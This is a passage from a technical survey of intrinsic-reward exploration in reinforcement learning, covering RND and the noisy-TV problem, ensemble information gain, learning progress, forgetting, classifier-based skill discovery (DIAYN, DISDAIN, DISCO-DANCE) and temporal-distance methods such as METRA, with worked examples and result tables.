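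### Why noise keeps its reward

Expected squared error splits into a reducible and an irreducible part, just as expected surprise does. For an outcome $y$ with mean $\mu$ and a prediction $\hat y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big] = (\mu-\hat y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

Training can remove only the first part.

The fair coin, now coded 0 and 1, has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. A model that has learned to predict 0.5 is off by 0.5 on every flip, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however often the agent flips the coin. Suppose there is also a lamp with a switch that always turns it on (coded 1). When the model predicts 0.4 for the lamp, its error is 0.36, and the agent prefers the switch to the coin. When the prediction reaches 0.6, the error is 0.16 and the agent goes back to the coin for good, because the coin's reward stays at 0.25 while the rewards for everything learnable fall below it.

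This is the noisy-TV problem, and RND solves only part of it. A coin flip produces only two images, heads and tails, and the predictor soon learns the target's output for both. Television static almost never repeats a frame, so prediction error can stay high even though the target's output for each frame is fixed.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this in *Curiosity-Critic* on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half shows its own fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's forward model, which they call a world model, predicted the fixed patterns. Guessing one half for every pixel would give an error of 7.07. With RND computed from the pixels, the error was 6.84, so the agent had learned almost nothing about the fixed patterns. With RND computed from the cell's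 coordinates, the error was 2.22. A designer using RND therefore has to keep noise out of its input.

### Disagreement and information gain

Rewarding disagreement between models eventually removes the coin's reward because their predictions can converge on the average of a random outcome. If three models predict 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 early in training, the variance of their predictions is 0.047. After many flips, all three predict about 0.5 and the variance is close to zero, although each model still has a squared error of about 0.25.

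Caron and colleagues show how an ensemble that predicts probabilities can estimate the expected information gain of an action:

$$\text{expected gain} \approx H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

Here $p_m$ is model $m$'s distribution over next states and $H$ is entropy. Suppose one model assigns heads a 90% chance and another assigns it 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The expected gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. Once both models assign heads a 50% chance, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A reward equal to the entropy of the average prediction would be 1 bit in both cases.

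Exact information gain requires the software to update its beliefs after every transition, which takes a lot of computation for a large network, and the agent learns the reward only after acting. The ensemble estimate is available beforehand, so Caron and colleagues use it in planning. The models generate simulated trajectories, the software adds the expected gain at each step, and the policy trains on the result. This partly answers the complaint that intrinsic rewards are reactive, since an agent can seek a transition that it has only simulated, but the method still depends on the models generating trajectories that contain transitions worth finding.

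The main drawback is computation, because every member needs its own training and predictions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* adds that agents using methods of this kind eventually stop exploring the noise, but only after collecting many samples of it. At first, the models disagree about the coin too. Networks with the same design and data may also make the same wrong prediction about an unfamiliar state, which then gets no bonus.

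Although information gain is guaranteed to fade to zero, it may fade slowly. For one standard type of model, Caron and colleagues give a rate of $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ the smoothness of the true dynamics. With $\alpha = 2$, halving this quantity takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 4,096 times as much in 20. The rate is for passively sampled data, so an agent that chooses its data well may do better.

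### Learning progress

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error in 1991, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was still no computationally feasible way to measure improvement. The obvious method compares the model's error on a transition just before and just after it trains on that transition, but this rewards the agent even for random outcomes such as coin flips. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, the coin gives 1, and the update moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward the outcome, to 0.55. The squared error on that flip drops from 0.25 to 0.2025, so the agent earns 0.0475 although the model has learned nothing true about the coin. The agent earns a similar amount on the next flip, whichever way it lands.

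One remedy is to compare the model with an older version of itself. γ-Progress, one of the methods compared in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, keeps a copy of the forward model whose weights slowly follow the current ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each update sets the copy's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the current model's. The agent's reward is how much lower the current model's prediction error is than the copy's. Once the model has learned a coin's odds well, both versions predict about 0.5, so the reward is near zero.

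*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) replaces the old copy with a prediction of its error. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring, keeps the dynamics model fixed for a set number of steps and records the logarithm of its mean squared error on each new transition, $\varepsilon_t$. At the next update, the dynamics model trains on the replay buffer while a second network, $g$, trains on the recorded errors. The reward is then

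$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

that is, the error expected from the previous model minus the error the current one actually made. Neither figure comes from a model that has just trained on the outcome in question, so a well-learned coin gives $\ln 0.25 - \ln 0.25 = 0$. Under the assumption of Gaussian noise, the paper proves that an idealised version of this reward is never less than a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero when the gain is zero.

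Because the reward uses a logarithm, halving an error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.0004 to 0.0002. An agent can therefore keep earning rewards by making tiny improvements to predictions that are already good. Rewarding progress also does little to lead the agent to places where the model has barely trained, since the old and new versions are about equally bad there.

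Bhaskara and Wang reward the progress still to come. They start from the total improvement in the model across every transition the agent has visited. If the error on one transition goes from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2 during training, the improvements are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They add up to 0.6, which is the error at the visit minus the error at the end. Without discounting, the whole sum reduces to this difference for each visit. The final error is unknown during training, so a second network, the critic $c$, estimates it:

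$$r_t = e_t - c(s_t,a_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the current error. After each update of the world model, the software measures the error on the same transition again and trains the critic to predict that number. On the random half of the grid, the critic came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the world model had finished learning.

The table gives the average error on the fixed patterns over five runs for every reward tested except a tabular variant of the critic.

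| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on coordinates | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

The one-update comparison did worse than random movement, as the coin example would suggest. Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts on the border between the halves. The poor result for visit counts is odd, since random pixels don't affect a count of cells. It may have more to do with how the policy learned from that bonus. The experiment didn't include an ensemble, so it doesn't show whether the critic is better than disagreement or only uses less compute.

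If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward stays high, the agent returns, and the extra visits correct the estimate. An overestimate is more dangerous because it lowers the reward for a cell the model could still learn, so the agent stays away and doesn't collect the data that would correct the estimate. In the grid, the critic's noise estimate for the learnable cells rose during about the first 500 steps, while the world model was still poor, but fell again as the model improved.

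### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting can also distort the reward. A predictor that trains only on recent data adjusts the same weights that produce its output for older states, so its prediction error on those states can grow. The reward for a state therefore falls when the agent visits it but can rise again as the agent visits other states.

*Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (Lee and Kim, 2019) described this problem in RND soon after its release. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) isolated the cause in a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent moved at random and saw its starting cell only at the beginning of each episode. RND's error on that cell kept falling when every episode lasted 200 steps, but eventually rose when each episode was ten steps longer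 than the last. By the millionth step, the lengthening episodes had reached about 4,500 steps, so the predictor went through thousands of updates on other cells before it was trained on the starting cell again. In a game, an agent that learns to survive longer has longer episodes, so getting better at the game can make its predictor forget more.

The Atari game Jamesbond has this structure, since the player moves in one direction and cannot turn back. Hwang and colleagues recorded an episode from a policy trained for 20 million frames, then used RND predictors saved after 20, 60 and 100 million frames to score the moments when the player was about to die. Because the footage was the same each time, any change in reward came from the predictor. At every one of these moments, the reward was lower at 60 million frames than at 20 million, and had risen again by 100 million. By then, the agent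 was getting a renewed bonus for heading into deaths it had seen many times.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent had begun to reach an ocean stage, with a different background and new enemies, and that training on this stage caused earlier scenes to be forgotten. The test clearly shows the forgetting, but it does not establish that the ocean stage caused it.

To measure how much forgetting hurts performance, a further experiment used exact visit counts, whose rate of forgetting can be controlled. In a task with six connected rooms, an agent with permanent counts reached an average task reward of 0.6. Multiplying all counts by 0.9995 at every iteration lowered the reward, and multiplying them by 0.999 brought it to almost zero. At 0.999, a visit loses half its weight in about 700 iterations, which is short compared with a training run of 10 million steps.

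The simplest fix is to keep training the predictor on old inputs. Lee and Kim stored past inputs with the target network's outputs and trained the predictor on random samples from this store. In a grid without task rewards, the predictor's error stayed lower in areas the agent had already explored, and the exploration score rose from 43.2 to 46.7 over 30 repetitions. As with the coin-flipping network, this protection lasts only while the old states stay in the store.

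FARCuriosity, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose, divides the memory among several predictors:

1. One RND predictor trains on the agent's current surroundings.
2. When its error exceeds ten times the recent average, the software stores the predictor, together with the observation that triggered the change, and starts a new one.
3. If a later observation closely matches a stored one, the software brings back the predictor that belongs to it.
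4. The store holds up to 800 predictors and replaces the least recently used.

In Jamesbond, the reward for the opening scene kept rising under ordinary RND but stayed roughly level under FARCuriosity after about 30 million frames. FARCuriosity's average score was 13,073, compared with 2,946 for ordinary RND and 3,061 for an agent with no intrinsic reward, so ordinary RND brought no benefit in this game.

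With three runs per game, FARCuriosity did better than RND in eight of 16 Atari games, mostly those with varied scenery. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored zero, while RND scored 210. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the software divided this game in the wrong places. Each new predictor starts untrained, so a needless division makes familiar states look new again. In Jamesbond, lowering the threshold from ten times the average to five times cut the score by about half.

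### When the bonus runs out too early

A predictor can also generalise so well that the reward disappears while much of the environment is still unexplored. Pecháč and colleagues collected 2,700 states from Montezuma's Revenge, trained RND on the states up to a given point, and found that its error on the later, unseen states fell toward zero. The random target's features differed between rooms but barely between frames within a room, so a predictor that fitted some of a room's frames also fitted the rest. Dividing by a running standard deviation can enlarge a weak reward without restoring the differences between states.

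Pathak and colleagues found that further training can make a policy worse when little reward remains. They trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros with only ICM's reward. On the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after another 1.5 million iterations of training there with the same reward. The agent could not get past a difficult point, and everything before that point was familiar, so almost no reward was left to guide the updates and the policy deteriorated.

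Pecháč and colleagues retrained the target, which keeps the prediction problem from becoming too easy. Their intrinsic reward stayed high for unseen states and peaked when the agent was about to find a new room. Agents also received one point for each increase in the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they averaged 5.3 points per episode with RND and between 7.8 and 8.9 with the three retrained targets. In Coinrun, a platform game, they averaged 0.25 with RND and 9.4 with two of the three retrained targets.

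The gains were uneven. In Gravitar, two of the three versions did worse than RND, and in Pitfall no agent scored. Pitfall's rooms look alike, and their blinking and moving creatures kept the reward from falling. A more sensitive target responds to small random details as well as small new ones.

### Language models and robots

A forward model for text only has to append the chosen token, so it never makes an error, an ensemble of such models never disagrees, and neither can provide a bonus. Predicting a random target still can, because the prediction error depends on how familiar the text is. i-MENTOR, a 2025 method for training language models to reason, uses this error to give a bonus to whole responses instead of single tokens. RND's weakness on static also applies here, so unusual but irrelevant text can earn this bonus, as it could earn MERCI's.

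On robots, the latest work uses prediction error to collect better training images. The system of Zarifis and colleagues, called DySCOVER, adds two rewards together. One is the error in reconstructing the image the robot sees, and the other is the forward model's error in predicting the next image's features. The raw prediction error favoured large, abrupt movements, because these change the features most and are therefore harder to predict. The adjusted version compares the error $e_t$ with a slowly updated estimate $b_t$ of the error usual for that state and action:

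$$r_t = \max\big(0,\ \ln e_t - \ln b_t\big)$$

(The actual formula adds a small constant inside each logarithm.) Once $b_t$ has reached 0.25, a movement that always has an error of 0.25 gets no reward, while an unexpected error of 0.50 gets 0.69. The drawback is that movements the model could learn, but only slowly, lose their reward just as noise does.

After 10 million simulated steps, the researchers tested the image model on 3,000 images of random robot positions. The baseline rewarded only reconstruction error.

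| Reward | Reconstruction error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 25.9% higher |
| Prediction error alone | 3.7% lower |
| Both, with raw prediction error | 6.8% lower |
| Both, with adjusted prediction error | 14.5% lower |

In three repeated runs, the standard deviation was 1.8% of the mean for the baseline and 4.1% for the adjusted version. The adjusted version's advantage is much larger than this variation, but the smaller differences in the table are not. Cutting the replay buffer from 200,000 images to 16,000 raised the adjusted version's error by only about 2%, possibly because a robot arm fixed in one place keeps returning to similar positions, unlike the player in Jamesbond.

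When the researchers added objects to the scene, the robot with the adjusted reward moved them more. The largest displacement in a rollout averaged 17.9 cm, compared with 12.2 cm for the baseline, and the image model's error on the objects was 17% lower. The experiments measured only image quality, not whether the robot would also be better at a task such as grasping.

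## Rewarding skills that a classifier can tell apart

The novelty bonuses described so far train a single behaviour to keep seeking unfamiliar states. Skill discovery instead trains many behaviours at once and rewards each for being easy for a classifier to identify. The policy receives a label $z$, called a skill, along with the state, so one network can make the agent run forward under one label and hop under another. This training uses no task reward. A designer can later pick the skill that does best on a task and train it further, or train a second policy to choose among the skills.

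The auxiliary model is a classifier that guesses the label from the state. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, use it in a method called DIAYN:

1. At the start of each episode, the software draws a label at random, with every label equally likely.
2. The policy acts under that label until the episode ends.
3. The classifier gives each label a probability for every state the agent reached.
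4. The policy earns more reward the higher the probability of the true label, plus a small bonus for acting randomly.
5. The classifier trains on the states and their true labels.

The bonus for randomness pushes the skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them, and the classifier may then misclassify it. Without any task reward, a simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and do flips. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line.

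### From mutual information to a reward

The mutual information between label and state is the amount of uncertainty about the label that seeing the state removes:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)\big]$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing label $z$, and $p(z \mid s)$ is the true probability that the agent was running skill $z$, given that it is in state $s$. With two equally likely skills, the mutual information is 1 bit if the state always identifies the label and 0 if the state is independent of the label.

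Nobody can compute $p(z \mid s)$ without knowing exactly how often each skill visits each state, so the classifier's estimate $q_\phi(z \mid s)$ takes its place. This gives the reward:

$$r = \log_2 q_\phi(z \mid s) - \log_2 p(z)$$

Its average differs from the mutual information only by the classifier's error:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = I(S;Z) - \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,q_\phi(z \mid s)\big)\big]$$

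The last term is never negative, so the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information. The bound is tight where the classifier has learned the true probabilities and loose where it lacks data. For example, a state that only skill 1 reaches identifies the skill perfectly, so the true probabilities would give a reward of 1 bit. If the classifier has never seen that state and gives each label a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0.

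*Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) converts the average reward into an effective number of skills, $2^{\mathbb{E}[r]}$. With 128 labels, perfect recognition gives an average reward of 7 bits, or 128 skills, while an average of 5 bits gives 32 skills.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) introduced an older method that uses the mutual information between the label and only the final state of a run. This method can also learn the probabilities $p(z)$ instead of fixing them, but then the software draws the most recognisable skills more often, so they get more training and become even more recognisable. On the simulated cheetah, Eysenbach and colleagues found that the method soon drew only a handful of its skills. DIAYN avoids this problem by keeping all labels equally likely.

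### Why familiar states give more reward

A classifier that counts visits can illustrate how one more visit changes the reward. Suppose it compares two skills by adding one to each skill's number of visits to a state, then dividing by the total. Only skill 1 has visited the state.

| Visits by skill 1 | Probability of label 1 | Reward for skill 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
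| 2 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Each visit to a state raises the reward for returning to it, which leads to more visits. An agent running skill 1 earns $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits, for returning to a state it has visited eight times, and nothing for entering a state neither skill has visited. The new state would give the same reward after eight visits, but the agent has no incentive to make them.

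Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, derive the general result that, with $N$ skills and perfect estimates for the states already visited, a known state can give a reward of up to $\log N$, while an unseen state gives 0. The same holds for methods that predict the state from the label instead of the label from the state. Adding a "none of these" class to the classifier lowers the reward for new states further, because the probability of the true label there approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit.

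This seems to conflict with a proof by Eysenbach and colleagues that, on a grid, the best possible solution for DIAYN divides all the states evenly among the skills, with each skill spending equal time in every state of its share. That solution would cover the whole grid, but the rewards during training can keep the policy from ever finding it. Campos and colleagues trained ten skills in a maze of rooms joined by narrow gaps. Most of the skills ended up in different parts of the starting room, and together they reached no more of the maze than a policy with random weights.

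The derivation assumes that a classifier gives every label the same probability in unseen states, but the trained classifiers extended their map of the starting room into parts of the maze that no skill had visited. A skill assigned to the room's eastern side might therefore receive full reward anywhere further east. Leaving the room would neither lower nor raise its reward, so the skill could stop as soon as it entered its own region.

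Campos and colleagues' remedy is to collect states from across the environment in a separate exploration stage, so that the policy doesn't determine which states the skills are learned from. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, then learns to represent these states with ten codes, each of which becomes a skill. When the policy is trained on a skill, its reward is the log-probability that the decoder assigns to its current state given that skill's code. This reward function stays fixed throughout policy training.

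The skills then spread across the whole maze, but the method needs a separate way to explore. State marginal matching, the two-player method described earlier, worked as the exploration stage in a simple maze but not in the one with narrow gaps, where the experimenters instead supplied states drawn evenly from the whole maze. The fixed reward also ignored walls, so policies got stuck at points close to their target in a straight line, and the experimenters needed another technique to free them.

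### Rewarding disagreement between classifiers

Strouse and colleagues' method, DISDAIN, keeps exploration and skill learning together and rewards the policy for reaching states where the classifier has little data. A classifier can be unsure of the label because two skills visit the same state (aleatoric uncertainty, which here only a change in the policy can remove) or because it has little data there (epistemic uncertainty). The ordinary skill reward is low in both cases. DISDAIN trains several classifiers and adds a bonus for their disagreement. This bonus is the ensemble estimate of information gain from the previous section, applied to labels instead of next states. As with the coin, the bonus is 0.53 bits in a new state where one classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. It is zero where two skills overlap and both classifiers have learned to give label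 1 a probability of 0.5.

The total reward is the skill reward, computed from the classifiers' average prediction, plus $\lambda$ times the bonus. In the new state the average is 0.5, so the skill reward is 0 and the total is $0.53\lambda$. Staying in the familiar state gives 0.85, so leaving gives more reward only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.6. If both untrained classifiers happened to output 0.5 in the new state, they would not disagree, the bonus would be 0, and leaving would give less reward than staying for any $\lambda$.

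The required weight $\lambda$ grows with the number of skills. With 128 labels, a familiar state can earn a skill reward of 7 bits, but two classifiers can disagree by at most 1 bit, so $\lambda$ may have to exceed 7. Strouse and colleagues used 10 in a grid world with two classifiers and 128 labels. They also set negative skill rewards to zero, which limits the penalty when the classifiers are confidently wrong. They first argued that this tightened the bound, but later withdrew the argument and now describe the step as a helpful rule of thumb.

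The grid world has four rooms and 104 states. The agent starts in a corner, each skill runs for 20 steps, and skills are told apart only by their final state. One state is too far away to reach in 20 steps, so at most 103 skills are possible. Agents without a bonus learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. Agents with DISDAIN explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with the best runs reaching about 90. These figures cover the better half of 20 runs for each method, so they indicate what each method can achieve more than what to expect from a single run. Using two classifiers without the bonus helped only a little.

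A plain count bonus, $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the final state, worked about as well as DISDAIN. Both bonuses made learning slower and more variable.

The larger test used 57 Atari games, with 64 labels, 20-step skills and three runs per game. The researchers tuned the settings on six of the games. DISDAIN's 40 classifiers shared an image encoder and were linear, because classifiers with hidden layers never converged. The DISDAIN bonus had a weight of 180, which suggests that the 40 classifiers disagreed only slightly. One control kept the ensemble but removed the bonus, and another replaced DISDAIN with an RND bonus. The table gives the number of games in which each method learned more skills than an agent with one classifier and no bonus.

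| Method | Any gain | More than 5 extra skills | More than 10 extra skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Ensemble without the bonus | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| RND bonus | 28 | 2 | 1 |

RND helped in about half the games, as would be expected by chance. When Strouse and colleagues varied the weight of the RND bonus, skill learning got worse once the bonus was about as large as the skill reward, and the best weight was about zero. They suggest that RND is better suited to fixed task rewards than to the skill reward, which changes constantly.

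That cannot be the whole explanation, because the count bonus was not designed for skills either, yet it did well in the grid. Another possible reason is that RND's bonus fades once the images are familiar, even if the classifiers still cannot label them, while the disagreement bonus lasts until the classifiers agree.

Learning more skills did not always lead to more exploration. The researchers could track the player's position in six games. DISDAIN clearly increased the number of places visited per episode in two of them, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, while all the methods did about equally well in the other four.

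### When the first skill to arrive uses up the bonus

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, object that one skill can use up the disagreement bonus for the others. All the skills share the same classifiers, so the first skill to explore a new room trains them on it and removes the bonus there for every other skill. In the two-skill example, once both classifiers give skill 1 a probability of 0.9 in the new room, skill 2 gets no bonus there and a skill reward of $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or −2.3 bits. If every state along the way counts, as in DIAYN, skill 2 must accept negative rewards while crossing the room to reach anything beyond it.

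DIAYN can sometimes overcome such a loss. When Eysenbach and colleagues placed an agent in a hallway leading to a large room, the agent learned skills that all passed through the hallway, because they could spread out in the room and earn more reward there. But the policy can only learn this after finding the later reward, which is harder in a maze with many gaps.

Kim and colleagues' method, DISCO-DANCE, has the skill closest to unexplored territory lead the others there:

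1. When most skills are recognisable, the software runs each one to its end and continues with random actions, several times over.
2. It finds the most isolated of the resulting end points and makes the skill that led there the guide, $z^*$.
3. Skills that the classifier still recognises poorly become apprentices. If there are too few, the software adds new skills.
4. Each apprentice $z^i$ loses reward for choosing actions differently from the guide in the same state.

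The penalty is

$$r_{\text{guide}} = -\alpha\,\big(1-q_\phi(z^i \mid s)\big)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,z^i)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s,z^*)\big) \quad \text{if } q_\phi(z^i \mid s) \le \epsilon$$

and zero otherwise, where $\pi$ is the policy's distribution over actions, $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\epsilon$ is the cutoff. An apprentice first follows the guide. When it becomes recognisable in the new area, the penalty stops and the skill reward pushes it away from the others. No other skill can use up this signal by arriving first. The price is extra interaction with the environment, because every search for a guide requires new runs of all the skills.

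The next table gives the percentage of map squares that the skills reached, averaged over ten runs. The ant mazes use the simulated four-legged robot.

| Method | Open 2D maze | 2D maze with narrow gaps | Open ant maze | Ant maze with the longest detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 100.0 | 52.4 | 72.7 | 22.5 |
| DISDAIN | 100.0 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 22.9 |
| DISCO-DANCE | 100.0 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 39.0 |

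In the maze with narrow gaps, DISCO-DANCE's coverage fell to 70.3 when it chose the skill that ended furthest from the others as the guide, without using the random actions. Separately, making all the other skills apprentices lowered coverage to 76.8.

DISDAIN did no better than DIAYN in the ant mazes, which fits the objection but does not prove it. Kim and colleagues note that DISDAIN needed billions of steps in its original grid world, and they blame short training for the weak results of all the bonus methods in a separate set of robot tasks. DISDAIN might therefore have done better in the ant mazes with more training.

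### Skills that differ only in pose

In the ant mazes, the classifiers received only the robot's position on the map. If they had also received its joint positions, the robot could have made its skills recognisable by standing in the starting corner with its legs bent differently for each one. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of behaviour in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, using 100 skills and a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. When a single classifier received the robot's velocities, tilt and joints, the reward rose faster than in any other version, but in most of the skills the robot stood still in different poses.

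They replaced it with three classifiers, one for velocities, one for tilt and one for joints, and averaged the three log-probabilities in the reward. With 100 labels, the reward for perfect recognition is 6.6 bits. A skill that stands still in a unique pose could get the full reward from the single classifier. If the joint classifier recognises that skill but the other two do no better than chance, the averaged reward is 2.2 bits, so the policy has to vary its movement to get the rest.

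| What the classifier sees | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocities | 42.9% |
| Velocities and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocities, tilt and joints | 22.2% |
| The same, split among three classifiers | 58.7% |

The coverage measure includes velocities and tilt but not joint angles, so it ignores variety in pose and exaggerates the failure of the single classifier with full information. The results also do not report variation between training runs. Even so, the stationary skills show that a designer cannot judge this kind of training by its reward curve.

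A classifier can also fail to start learning, because at first the label hardly affects what the policy does. The classifier then has nothing to learn, and its reward gives the policy no reason to behave differently for different labels. Random starting positions make this worse, because they cause larger differences between episodes than the label does. When tuning DIAYN as a baseline, *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) got distinguishable skills in environments with random starting positions by giving each label a fixed preference for certain actions. Pausing the policy's training so that the classifier could learn first did not help.

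Even a perfect classifier would not make the agent seek information. Viteri and colleagues built a five-state environment in which one initial action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Under the exact DIAYN objective, every optimal set of skills takes that action at most half the time. The objective itself causes this shortfall, so a bonus that only corrects the classifier's estimates would not remove it.

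Much recent work therefore uses mutual information to keep behaviours distinct and gets the behaviours from another source. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) argues this after examining five earlier methods, which use sources such as recorded motions and task rewards. Its own method uses competitive games. In *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) combined DIAYN and the DISDAIN bonus with a reward for resembling unlabelled clips of six gaits. The resulting skills worked on a real four-legged robot.

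In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a simulated humanoid with 69 controls, on which plain DIAYN produced no meaningful movements. Before the agent acts, they use 20 recorded motions, including walking, running and punching, to train the model that will recognise skills. The model maps each state to a direction, and all states from one motion get nearly the same direction. Each skill is also a direction, and the agent's reward is higher the more closely the state's direction matches the skill's.

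Training then alternates between two kinds of skill. For directions that belong to recorded motions, the model is frozen, so the reward is fixed and leads the policy to imitate the recording. For random directions, a copy of the model keeps learning from the agent's data, with a penalty for drifting from the original. The reward still favours familiar states, but the designer has chosen what is familiar. From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts, which let it reach goals in any direction. (Rho and colleagues also tried METRA, which rewards distance travelled instead of recognisability, but it gave no reward for a walking cycle that ends in the pose where it began.)

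*UpSkill* (2026) uses mutual information to train language models on problems with checkable answers. The model receives a label with each problem, and the aim is for different labels to produce different solutions, so that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Mutual information alone does not ensure this, because it would be just as high if each label changed only the first word of the answer, much as an agent's skills can be told apart when they differ only in the pose it holds while standing still.

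## Learning a distance from the agent's own trajectories

A reward based on a classifier is just as high for two skills that end one step apart as for two that end a thousand steps apart, provided the classifier can tell them apart fully. A reward based on distance is larger for skills that end further away, which encourages the agent to travel. But straight-line distance and the difference between images are poor guides to how hard a place is to reach. Two spots on either side of a wall may be 10 cm apart but take 40 steps to walk between, and switching off a light changes every pixel of a camera image without moving the agent.

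Temporal distance instead counts the steps between two states. The shortest temporal distance is the fewest steps any policy could take to get from one state to the other. It depends only on the environment, so it stays the same throughout training. The distance under the current policy is the average number of steps that policy takes, so it changes as the policy does. If an agent averages 12 steps to reach a goal it could reach in 3, the distance under its policy is 12 and the shortest distance is 3. Both distances can depend on direction, since dropping off a ledge may take one step and climbing back up may take 20. An agent observes only its own trajectories, so it can measure the distance under its policy directly but has to infer the shortest distance.

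### Fitting the current policy's distances

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, alternate between measuring the policy's distances and using them to improve the policy:

1. The agent runs its policy for an episode and stores the trajectory.
2. A network $d$ trains on pairs of states from recent episodes. For states at steps $i$ and $j$ of the same episode, with $i$ earlier, the target is $j-i$.
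3. A person or the software picks a goal $g$ from the states the agent has recently reached.
4. The policy trains on the reward $-d(s_t, g)$, a penalty that shrinks as the agent gets closer to the goal.

When no person is involved, the software picks the state with the largest estimated distance from the start as the goal. The agent acts at random in the last tenth of each episode, which lets it explore around the goal it has just reached.

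A real robot hand learned to turn a valve 180 degrees in eight hours from camera images, with a human operator choosing the goal ten times. It did about as well as with a manually designed reward. With no human input, simulated robots travelled further than robots using DIAYN's skills, although Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distance travelled favours a method that maximises distance.

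To see how the alternation finds shorter routes, suppose the policy goes from A through B, C and D to the goal. The distances from these four states are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the penalties add up to 10. There is also a shortcut from A through E, which is one step from the goal. If the network has learned E's distance correctly, the penalties on the shortcut add up to 4 + 1 = 5, the policy switches to it, and the next round of fitting lowers A's distance to 2. If the agent has never visited E and the network estimates its distance as 7, the penalties on the shortcut add up to 4 + 7 = 11. The agent then keeps to the long route and collects no data that could correct the estimate.

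Hartikainen and colleagues prove that no distance to the goal grows from one round to the next, and that once the distances stop changing, they are the shortest possible. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the policy trains to its optimum before the distances are fitted again. It also assumes that the distances are exact for that policy, which rules out the wrong guess for E. The real algorithm instead updates both networks a little at a time. The proof can probably be extended to this case, but the paper doesn't do so.

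Uncertain outcomes cause a further problem, because the training pairs include only journeys that succeeded. Suppose a risky route reaches the goal in two steps 10% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end, while a safe route always takes three steps. The learned distance is 2 for the risky route and 3 for the safe one, so an agent that minimised distance would take the risky route and fail nine times out of ten. Adding up the distances along the way can penalise the failures, but only if the network gives the dead end a large distance. That distance is also a guess, because no training pair starts at the dead end and finishes at the goal.

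The method also needs recent data, since old trajectories reflect distances under an old policy. In the experiments, the distance network was trained on only the latest 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

### METRA

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) estimates the shortest distance instead, and uses it to learn skills. It starts from the mutual information between skill and state, which does not depend on how far apart the states are. If one skill always ends $x$ steps to the right of the start and another ends $x$ steps to the left, the mutual information is 1 bit for any $x$. METRA replaces it with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. For these two skills the new measure equals $x$, so it grows as their end states move apart.

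After several simplifications, the reward is movement in a learned embedding $\phi$ along the direction $z$ that defines the skill:

$$r = \big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z, \qquad \lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert \le 1 \ \text{ for adjacent states}$$

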